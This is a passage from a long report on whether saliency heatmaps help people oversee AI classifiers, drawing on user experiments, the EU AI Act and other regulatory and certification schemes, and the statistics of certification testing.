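| Studies the marked shadow | 50 | 0.4 | 112.4 |
| Glances at the map to see whether it lies on the lung | 5 | 0.05 | 100.3 |

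Checking for the scratch with the heatmap takes about a quarter of the effort of the next best option, but for the shadow, the radiologist would do better to read the film without the heatmap.

The last row is the most worrying, because people decide whether to check based on how many errors they expect to find. A radiologist who believes that glancing at the heatmap works as well as reading the film from scratch expects a cost of 15.7 and stops reading films from scratch. The actual cost is 100.3, which is higher than it would be without the heatmap.

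Even in the scratch example, the heatmap helps the inspector check the AI only when the AI reports a scratch. If the AI misses one, the map gives the inspector no particular place to look, so the inspector has to search the whole casing.

### Factory workers, and the pooled evidence

The best experimental results for heatmaps come from inspection tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) reports the chest X-ray experiment in which explanations raised radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points. It also reports an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Workers who saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy 7.7 points higher than those who saw only the AI's answer (confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0).

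The larger gain in the factory fits the idea that explanations help more when the AI's output is easy to check, since a product defect is presumably easier to confirm by eye than a lung lesion. But the two intervals overlap, and the experiments differed in many other ways. The X-ray result also fits, because its whole benefit was fewer false alarms, which are the errors a person can check by looking at a marked spot.

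Most other experiments have been less encouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone (reported in Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*). About half of the experiments included explanations, but these didn't significantly improve decisions (noted in Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, *Explanations are a Means to an End*). An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found only nine suitable studies among hundreds and reached the same conclusion about explanations.

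The comparison with the better of the two is demanding because, although AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, a person working with a more accurate AI often does worse than the AI would alone. The pooled result is also consistent with the factory experiment. If explanations help with scratches but not with shadows, and most of the pooled tasks are more like shadows, the average effect will be near zero.

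### How much an ideal user could gain

When a trial finds no benefit from an explanation, the explanation may have been useless, people may have used it badly, or there may have been nothing left to gain. Guo and colleagues propose a test that separates these possibilities. They first define the decision by listing the possible states of the world (pneumonia or not) and the possible actions (treat or don't), and giving each combination a score. They then calculate how well an ideal user would do, who knows exactly how often each state goes with each piece of information and always takes the action with the best expected score.

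Let $R_\varnothing$ be the ideal user's average score when they know only how common each state is, and $R_X$ their score when they also see the case itself. The difference

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

is the most that looking at individual cases can add. For example, suppose half of all films show pneumonia, a right diagnosis scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and an ideal user could diagnose 92% of films correctly. Then $R_\varnothing$ is 0.5, $R_X$ is 0.92 and $\Delta$ is 0.42. If radiologists who see the classifier's score already diagnose 89% correctly, a heatmap can add at most 3 points, however good it is.

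The ceiling is the same for every explanation. Software computes a heatmap $Z$ from the film $X$ and the AI's output $\hat{Y}$, so an ideal user who has those two learns nothing more from the map:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

A heatmap can therefore help only people who don't already use all the information in the film. To find out how much it could help, Guo and colleagues recommend first recording people's decisions without the explanation and calculating how much an ideal user could improve on them. They then measure the actual effect by comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't.

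The researchers illustrate the calculation with a decision about whether to order a biopsy, based on real chest X-rays and patient records. The information in the cases could raise the ideal user's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without it. LIME and SHAP explanations carried less of that information than similar past cases did. None of the explanations added much to the decisions the researchers had inferred from radiology reports.

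The calculation needs many cases with known answers. X-rays are too varied to treat each one separately, so the software groups similar ones together, and the estimated ceiling depends on the grouping. Radiologists could also exceed the ceiling if they know something that isn't in the data, such as how ill the patient looks.

### Two older experiments measured against the ceiling

Guo and colleagues applied the test to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed their accuracy.

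| Task | Explanation | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | LIME heatmap over the words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |

People are poor at recognising fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal user could have got from the text, so an explanation had plenty of room to improve them. With book and beer reviews, the explanations gave an ideal user almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by running a small pilot without explanations.

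Accuracy rose by 7 points with the random heatmap, even though it coloured words without regard to the model. The LIME scores can therefore account for at most the remaining 3 points, and because the intervals overlap, even that may be chance. Perhaps any colouring made people read more closely or take the AI more seriously. This isn't a general rule, since Colin and colleagues found no such benefit from uninformative maps in the husky and wolf task. But without a random map in the trial, researchers could easily credit an attribution method with an effect it doesn't have.

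Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answers. People can't use a statement of the AI's overall accuracy to check any single answer, but it might still improve their decisions by leading them to trust their own knowledge when the AI is unreliable. This is a good objection to the "only" in the claim, but it does little to support the pneumonia heatmap, which doesn't show how often the classifier is right.

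### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Overall accuracy can hide a worse response to wrong advice, so Mishra and colleagues measured how often people followed correct advice separately from how often they rejected wrong advice. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. The advice came from a language model that was given photographs and technical details of each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

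| Display | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate conclusions as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations significantly increased how often people followed correct advice but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice (p = 0.515). Separate conclusions significantly increased how often people followed the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement between the two conclusions was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Participants still followed the AI more when the conclusions agreed, and they didn't become more careful when the conclusions conflicted. A hospital system that shows one result from the X-ray and another from the patient's records might have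 the same effect, because users could take two matching results as independent confirmation.

Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points with explanations, because the advice was usually right. Even the group with explanations and separate conclusions got only 66.9% of the cars right, while following the AI every time would have got 75% right. When participants overruled the AI, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right. Human oversight, which European law requires for high-risk systems, therefore reduced accuracy in this experiment compared with following the AI alone.

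The study tested short text explanations on used-car buyers rather than heatmaps on radiologists. But the pattern resembles that in the melanoma study, where explanations also made clinicians agree with the AI more often, apparently whether it was right or wrong.

### Explanations that nobody reads closely

An explanation can reveal an error only if people look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In some sessions, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it.

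This sounds worse than it is. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well, and in all these cases the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, so there was little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. That is sensible if checking takes effort, but when a radiologist and the classifier both overlook the same pneumonia, the radiologist has no reason to study the heatmap, even if it contains a clue.

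When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well. Highlighting in the data table, the format closest to a heatmap, made no significant difference to how often they switched, while bar charts and texts with the same information made switching much more likely. Among people without experience of AI, those who read the texts switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the texts were persuasive but barely helped them recognise errors.

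*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* reports a similar problem with highlighted words. In that study, 136 people judged whether an AI had correctly answered questions about a short text. It was wrong half the time, and participants noticed only 52% of its wrong answers. These are the results for the groups with highlighting and their control group:

| Explanation | Share of AI answers judged correctly |
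|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| LRP | 73% |
| Words highlighted by people | 72% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 72% |

The differences between the groups weren't significant. People rated the human highlighting as more helpful than the two computed kinds, but it didn't lead to better judgements. Across the study, people who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly (r = −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (r = −0.38).

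These correlations don't prove that helpful-looking maps lower performance, because anyone inclined to trust an AI that is wrong half the time will make more mistakes, whatever the maps look like. But the correlations are another reason not to treat a high rating as a sign that people are catching errors.

### Concepts and similar cases

Concept explanations, which name what the model has detected, may be easier to check than a heatmap of a shadow. A skin-cancer model might first report "plaque" or "scale", each with a score, and then derive its diagnosis from those reports. A dermatologist can look to see whether there is a plaque, but that doesn't show whether the diagnosis follows from it.

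Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 dermatology doctors and trainees. Participants could also change a concept's score with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis, so the model apparently gave little weight to features that the doctors considered relevant. A heatmap can't reveal this kind of mismatch. Doctors who had concepts and sliders diagnosed 75.0% of images correctly, while those who also had heatmaps diagnosed 81.7% correctly. In so small a study, this difference could be chance (p = 0.09). No group worked without concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts helped.

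A second experiment, with 104 lay people playing blackjack, included a group that saw no explanations. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time with concept explanations and 84.6% without them. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The gain across both models was only just significant in a one-sided test. Players who saw explanations also agreed with the model more often, so they may have gained mainly by following a model that was usually right.

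An AI can also show similar past cases, such as three earlier films with certain diagnoses for a radiologist to compare with the current one. With fake hotel reviews, similar cases gave a gain of 8 points, only slightly more than the random heatmap. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared similar cases, feature scores, rules and counterfactuals among 288 people who decided on loan applications. None of the four improved accuracy by the researchers' preset standard. Counterfactuals came closest, although participants found them harder to understand than feature scores. Similar cases can also mislead people. In an earlier stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano describe, people were more likely to follow a confident but wrong AI when it showed them examples than when it gave other kinds of explanation.

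### Deciding before seeing the advice

Without changing the explanation, a hospital could have radiologists record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Spillner and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments on deciding first. In one, people who did so agreed with the AI less often. In another, deciding first improved joint performance. In the third, it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked it less.

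The drawback is that people may cling to their first answer. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the longer someone had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. This protects them against wrong advice but also keeps them from accepting a correction.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, also found that people tend to keep their own answer when they disagree with an AI. Across ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and colonoscopy, people who disagreed with the AI rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time but accepted its right answers only 34% of the time.

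### Keeping the two judgements separate

Berger and colleagues therefore propose not to show people the advice at all. One person and the AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides without having seen either answer. Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of each person and $p_A$ the accuracy of the AI. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the whole procedure is

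$$p_H\,p_A + p_H\,(1 - p_A)\,p_H + (1 - p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If each radiologist is right on 80% of films and the classifier is right on 90%, together they are right on 92.8%, which is better than either alone. They would need the second radiologist for 26% of the films.

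Real errors aren't independent, because a difficult film is difficult for everyone. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the procedure on more than 41,000 human decisions from existing studies. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points on average. Compared with 16 versions of AI advice that included an explanation, it was better than 11, about equal to two and worse than three. The three that did better all came from the study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's decision was little better than chance. Explanations hadn't significantly improved dermatologists' accuracy, but the procedure produced a gain of 3 points.

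These results come from recombining decisions that people had already made, so they don't show whether the procedure works as well in a busy clinic. It also takes more work, since the AI and the first person disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The procedure is worse than giving people advice at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than people who saw the advice, though it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Both radiologists have to be right to overrule a wrong classifier, and with an accuracy of 80% each, that happens on only 64% of films. If the two differences in accuracy stayed the same, the procedure would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. A hospital that wants the fewest wrong diagnoses would then have good reason to choose it over a heatmap,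 but a hospital that mainly fears a rare, dangerous failure of the classifier, such as one caused by a new X-ray machine, would not.

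## What laws, standards and certification schemes ask of explanations

Before a manufacturer can sell the pneumonia classifier to hospitals, it faces regulators' and certifiers' requirements for explanations. None of the main European and American laws, standards and certification schemes specifically requires a heatmap. They mostly require that users can interpret the output or that developers have searched for faults, and they leave it to the manufacturer to decide how to do this and to gather the evidence.

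### Interpretable output under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest requirements for products to high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need a third-party assessment under EU product law. Most diagnostic software needs one, so the pneumonia classifier would count as high-risk.

The manufacturer doesn't have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing federation, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review puts medical devices in the second group.

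Article 13 requires the provider, here the manufacturer, to design the system so that deployers such as hospitals can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so a system without that ability can still comply.

Interpreting an output differs from knowing how the network reached it. If the instructions stated that 70% of films scoring about 0.9 turned out to show pneumonia (an invented figure), that would help a radiologist interpret a score of 0.91. No heatmap contains this information.

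Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. It must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. A heatmap can count as such a tool, in which case its role is to safeguard the decision.

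Showing that a heatmap fulfils the article is harder, because the duty concerns what people can do with the system. A heatmap that led radiologists to follow the classifier more often, whether the classifier was right or wrong, would work against the duty to keep them aware of automation bias. The obvious evidence would be a comparison of radiologists' decisions with and without the heatmap, but the Act doesn't require one. Annex IV requires only that the technical documentation include an assessment of the measures needed to help users interpret the output.

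The Omnibus didn't change either article. In the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, the amendments pass from Article 11 to Article 17. Three other amendments could still reduce what a manufacturer or hospital has to show:

- The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that can limit Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products, where product law already gives equal or better protection. Articles 13 and 14 might then apply to the classifier only in part.
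- Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may submit the technical documentation in a simplified form, which assessors must accept.
- Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but needn't guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital could run a course on reading heatmaps without showing that its radiologists read them correctly afterwards.

The last change doesn't remove the separate duty of deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

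The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system that looks for cosmetic scratches on a metal casing would usually not be subject to these duties, although heatmaps have performed best in experiments on inspection tasks.

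### Explanations for the person affected

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The article does not impose a design duty on manufacturers.

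The article covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes AI for assessing creditworthiness and for triage of emergency patients. Ordinary diagnostic devices aren't listed, but the pneumonia classifier would be covered if the manufacturer also sold it for deciding which emergency patients doctors see first.

A heatmap wouldn't be enough for such a patient. It doesn't show whether a doctor reviewed the score, how much weight the score had or what else the hospital considered. The patient may also be unable to read it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a heatmap over blood count values, which can help the attending doctor but makes nothing clearer to a medical layperson. A short written account from the hospital would serve the patient better and wouldn't require an attribution method.

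European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that the law doesn't specify how complete this information must be.

### Who checks compliance, and against what

Article 43 of the AI Act governs conformity assessment. For a medical device, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the medical device rules, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task, carries out the assessment.

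Annex VII of the Act gives the notified body access to the training and test data and lets it demand further evidence or tests, so it doesn't have to rely on heatmaps. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run suitable tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model, so it could run the label-swapping test. These powers are probably more useful for finding spurious cues than the duty to make the output interpretable.

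The 2026 amendment allows bodies already designated under the medical device rules to assess AI devices under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for embedded systems take effect.

These bodies still need an agreed measure of interpretability. The AI Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The EU cited delays in preparing these standards as one reason for amending the Act, and it instructed the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the Act and product law.

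The delay also affects manufacturers that want to avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Where they don't, an outside assessor has to judge, without a set pass mark, whether an output is interpretable.

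### A catalog that names heatmaps

Poretschkin and colleagues' guideline is far more specific. It is a voluntary assessment catalog for developers and assessors from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, first published in German in 2021.

The developer first rates how much harm a lack of transparency could cause, and a low rating exempts the system from the remaining transparency criteria. Poretschkin and colleagues give a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace as an example of a high rating. They rate a door that opens by face recognition as low, because a guard who checks a disputed case compares faces by eye and gains nothing from a list of facial features. The same reasoning could apply to a radiologist who reads the film anyway, but the catalog rates diagnosis as high.

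For a medium or high rating, the developer must document why no interpretable model was suitable and which explanation method the system uses instead. LIME and Shapley values are among the acceptable methods. Criterion TR-R-UA-ME-05 requires documented tests of the explanations. In the suggested test for heatmaps, people judge whether the highlighted parts of the image are relevant to the classification, and the tester examines how far the heatmap is still confined to specific areas when the classification is wrong.

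The first part tests plausibility, because it compares the explanation with where a person thinks the evidence lies. The criterion also instructs testers to consider the explanation's fidelity, and the matching requirement, TR-R-UA-CR-01, suggests that an explanation should accurately reflect the AI application, including any errors in the model. The suggested test doesn't measure fidelity, so a developer who used only this test could report good results for a heatmap method that hides the model's errors.

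The second part could reveal more, but the catalog doesn't state which result counts as good. If the classifier reports pneumonia in a healthy patient, a compact red patch over one lung would make the false alarm look well founded, whereas colour scattered over the whole film might warn the radiologist. But a compact patch over an electrode would point to the cause of the error. The tester needs to decide in advance which patterns would help the intended user recognise a mistake.

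The catalog covers faithfulness in a separate group of criteria for experts. TR-R-EX-ME-03 requires a "sanity check" that the explanation method gives insight into the model. Poretschkin and colleagues refer to Adebayo and colleagues for guidance and give the test with shuffled training labels as an example. An assessor would usually have to rely on the manufacturer for this test, because it requires the full training data and a complete new training run.

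Other suggested criteria apply to the display as well as the attribution method. Similar images should get similar heatmaps, and distorting an image should lower both the model's confidence and the strength of the heatmap. A display that stretches every heatmap to the full range of colours would fail the second criterion with any attribution method, so the tester needs the raw scores or a common colour scale.

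The catalog also provides for a study to show that people with roughly the same qualifications as the intended users find the explanations clear and comprehensible. Such a study can reveal a confusing display, but people may find an explanation clear and still infer more from it than it supports. Since the catalog lets the developer choose the questions, the developer could also test whether radiologists recognise what the heatmap does not establish.

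A heatmap can thus meet the catalog's requirements, both as evidence for experts and as a feature for users. The value of meeting them depends on the developer, who defines and must justify most of the criteria and target values. In the section for experts, the developer should preferably use quantitative criteria and must give a reason for any qualitative one. An assessor who receives only the human judgements from ME-05 should also ask for the sanity check.

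### A certificate that uses explanations to look for faults

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, takes a narrower view of explanations. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalog behind the company's Trusted AI certificate. The certificate states that a system meets the catalog's requirements, which cover secure software, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. It is neither an accredited certification nor the assessment required by the AI Act, although the company expects its approach to meet the coming standards.

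Explainability is one of 13 sections in the functional requirements. Developers should use explanation methods during development to find ways the model might fail, to understand the data and to detect data leakage, where information from the test data has slipped into training. Explanations therefore play a mainly auxiliary role in certification, as debugging tools. Certification relies mostly on the statistical test of performance on independently sampled data.

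Schweighofer and colleagues know of no current method that can establish that a model uses the correct features, but they say explanations may help to show that it uses incorrect ones, such as watermarks. A heatmap that marked the hospital's label would therefore be useful in an audit of the pneumonia classifier, while one that marked the lung would prove little.

Manufacturers of medical software could easily make two of the typical mistakes listed in the catalog. One is to become overconfident in a model because a local explanation highlights the centre of the object. The other is to show users an explanation to indicate how far they can trust a prediction, when a method for estimating uncertainty would be appropriate. A red patch next to a score of 0.91 could be an example of the second mistake, since the patch isn't necessarily related to the chance that the score is wrong.

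A related section requires developers to inspect individual decisions. Auditors have found that developers focus on cases that meet their expectations and overlook those where the model does badly. The same could happen with heatmaps if the manufacturer chooses which films to examine.

Schweighofer and colleagues wrongly list integrated gradients as a global method. It computes scores for one input at a time, so an auditor who relied on their classification could mistake a single heatmap for an account of the whole model. The mistake doesn't affect the certificate's main requirements.

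The catalog doesn't require heatmaps for certification. A developer could use them to document a search for faults, but attractive heatmaps couldn't make up for a failed performance test. Most accredited schemes in 2025 addressed explanations even less. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, they focused on management practices, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, or on single aspects of performance.

### Cars and aircraft

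Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft. The AI Act leaves these products to sector-specific laws, which are to incorporate corresponding requirements over time. When the Commission makes rules for AI safety components under the civil aviation regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires it to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including those on interpretation and oversight.

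For road vehicles, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Interpretability analysis can be part of the search for these conditions. If heatmaps suggested that a pedestrian detector relied on the kerb, engineers could test it on roads without one.

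ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of safety work to AI components in vehicles. The manufacturer builds an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI is safe enough, and supports each claim with evidence. A heatmap could support the claim that engineers had looked for a certain fault, but not a claim about how often a detector misses pedestrians, which requires tests on suitable scenes.

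The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes explainability objectives in its guidance on machine learning. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA distinguishes explanations for pilots and other users during operation from explanations for developers, authorities and accident investigators. In November 2025 it published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, a step from guidance towards formal rules.

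A heatmap alone would have trouble meeting EASA's definition. It might be understandable and timely, but the applicant would also have to show that it is reliable. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues, specialists from research institutes and companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, found that methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. The faithfulness tests developed since then have only partly filled this gap.

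Delseny and colleagues also show why the required explanation depends on what the person has to do:

- If a system is fully autonomous, investigators may need an explanation after an accident to find the cause, determine how far the fault extends and check the repair.
- If a system can hand over control, the pilot or driver has to understand the situation, the reason for the handover and the possible actions within a very short time. An account of the model's internal logic isn't necessary and may even slow the person down.
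- If a person reviews the system's decisions, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, Delseny and colleagues consider explanations essential. The reviewer has to understand why the model chose one diagnosis among several.

Heatmaps seem best suited to the last case, which includes the pneumonia classifier, but they don't show why the evidence favours one diagnosis over another.

For drivers, Delseny and colleagues suggest an augmented reality display of detected threats and the vehicle's planned path. The display presents the system's output, though it may resemble a heatmap. A box around a pedestrian shows that the car has detected someone there, but not which pixels led to the detection. The driver can check the box by looking at the road.

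The group's paper ends with open research questions, including whether and how far certification needs explainability, and when an explanation is acceptable. It therefore does not support the claim that aviation certification requires heatmaps.

### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, explanations can determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026.

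The pneumonia classifier can't use this exemption, however good its heatmap is, because it analyses X-rays and the exemption also requires that software not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. Whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation matters only for software that meets this condition, such as a program that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's records. Coloured scores for each item in the records might help the doctor review the recommendation, but the doctor would also need to know the medical grounds for it and the data behind it.

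In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for AI that counts as a medical device. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available. They aren't binding and don't require a heatmap.

US rules on radiology software are stricter about marks on an image. The federal category for triage software, which moves urgent films to the front of the queue, covers devices that do not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location in the original image". If the manufacturer sells the classifier only for triage but adds a heatmap over the film, the product no longer fits this category and would probably count as software for detection, or for detection and diagnosis.

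All these categories are in class II, the middle of three risk classes, but they have different special controls, the conditions that a type of device must meet. For detection software, the manufacturer has to provide performance tests showing that it improves readers' results, while for triage software the tests have to show that the triage is effective. A manufacturer that adds a heatmap therefore has more to prove. In the European Union, by contrast, the class of diagnostic software depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do, so a heatmap would normally make no difference.

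The US approach is useful for evaluating heatmaps because it treats a mark as something that changes what radiologists do and requires evidence of the result. The mark's purpose isn't decisive, because an overlay that the manufacturer calls an explanation still directs attention to a location. However, the required tests usually compare radiologists who use the whole product with radiologists who don't, so they don't isolate the heatmap's contribution.

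### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Role of the explanation | Kind of evidence accepted | Is a heatmap enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Required feature if it is the means of making output interpretable; safeguard for the user | Technical documentation and instructions for use; no set test of users | Not by itself, though it can be one of the tools |
| AI Act, Article 43 | Possible evidence for the assessor | Documentation, data and further tests, including the notified body's own | No |
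| AI Act, Article 86 | Information for the affected person | A clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Fraunhofer catalog | Evidence for experts and feature for users | Human judgement of relevance, sanity check, user study; the developer sets most criteria | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| TÜV AUSTRIA catalog | Aid in finding faults | Record of the search for faults, alongside statistical performance tests | No |
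| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Aid in finding weaknesses | Safety analysis and tests that support an argument about the remaining risk | No |
| EASA guidance | Evidence for developers, authorities and investigators; support for users | Demonstration that the information is understandable, reliable, relevant and timely | Not without evidence of reliability |
| US exemption for decision support | Condition for not counting as a device | Information that lets a professional review the basis independently | Never for software that analyses images |
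| US rules for radiology detection software | Mark that directs the reader's attention | Tests showing that readers perform better | Only as part of a product that passes these tests |

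## Whether explanation outputs can justify a certificate

Suppose the manufacturer of the pneumonia classifier applies for a certificate and submits X-ray test results and 300 heatmaps that highlight the lungs. Some researchers would base the decision on the test results alone. Others argue that no test of a model's answers can rule out certain faults, so an assessor also needs evidence about how the model works. Many people who work on certification would accept explanations, but only as a small part of the evidence.

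### Testing on random cases

Nobody can predict from the training process how a large network will behave. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) therefore argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that certificates should be based on measured behaviour. They wrote the paper to criticise the draft AI Act, which they thought demanded a lot of documentation but set no testable level of quality.

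The proposal by Nessler and colleagues starts with a definition of the domain precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it. For X-ray software, this would include the machine's specification and how staff position patients. The manufacturer then derives minimum performance levels from a risk analysis. After training has finished, the tester draws independent random cases from the domain and checks whether the model reaches those levels. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about a fixed set would eventually enter the training process, if only through what the engineers remember.

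They compare this kind of test with a drug trial. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a trial can show that a drug helps even if its mechanism is unknown. By the same reasoning, a certificate for the pneumonia classifier wouldn't require an account of how the network reaches its answers.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a classifier's test results may be harder to transfer than a drug's trial results. A drug usually works in much the same way in two hospitals because their patients' bodies do, while a classifier that relies on a hospital's label may work in one hospital and fail in the next. Some knowledge of the classifier's mechanism would help to predict where it will fail. Nessler and colleagues would answer that the certificate covers only the domain from which the tester drew the cases.

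One of the three authors works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells a certificate based on this approach. The statistical argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest and is easy to check.

### What 300 films and 300 heatmaps can show

If a system fails on a share $p$ of all cases in its domain, the chance that it gets through 300 independent random cases without a failure is $(1 - p)^{300}$. For $p = 0.01$ this is

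$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 test cases without failure less than 5% of the time. A tester who observes no failures in 300 cases can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

No pneumonia classifier is likely to do that well. The invented certificate requires the classifier to find at least 90% of pneumonia cases. If an assessor tests it on 300 random pneumonia films, a classifier that finds exactly 90% of cases will miss 30 on average, but it will miss 21 or fewer in just under 5% of such tests. To have 95% confidence that the classifier meets the requirement, the assessor should therefore pass it only if it misses at most 21 films, which means finding at least 93% of them.

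Now suppose a reviewer looks at heatmaps of 300 random films and finds all of them plausible. The same arithmetic applies, but it limits something else. It shows that this reviewer would find fewer than about 1% of the heatmaps in the domain implausible. To get from there to a claim about the network, the assessor needs to know how often a wrong reason produces an implausible map. Let $q$ be the share of films on which the classifier relies on a spurious cue, and $d$ the chance that the map looks implausible when it does. The share of implausible maps is then at least $q\,d$, so

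$$q \le \frac{0.01}{d}$$

| Chance $d$ that reliance on a cue shows in the map | Upper limit for $q$ after 300 plausible maps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 0% | None |

If a classifier responds only to the brightness of the film, $d$ may be close to zero. The classifier could then produce three hundred plausible heatmaps while using the wrong cue on every film. Assessors rarely know $d$, and the mixed results of faithfulness tests give them no reason to assume it's high.

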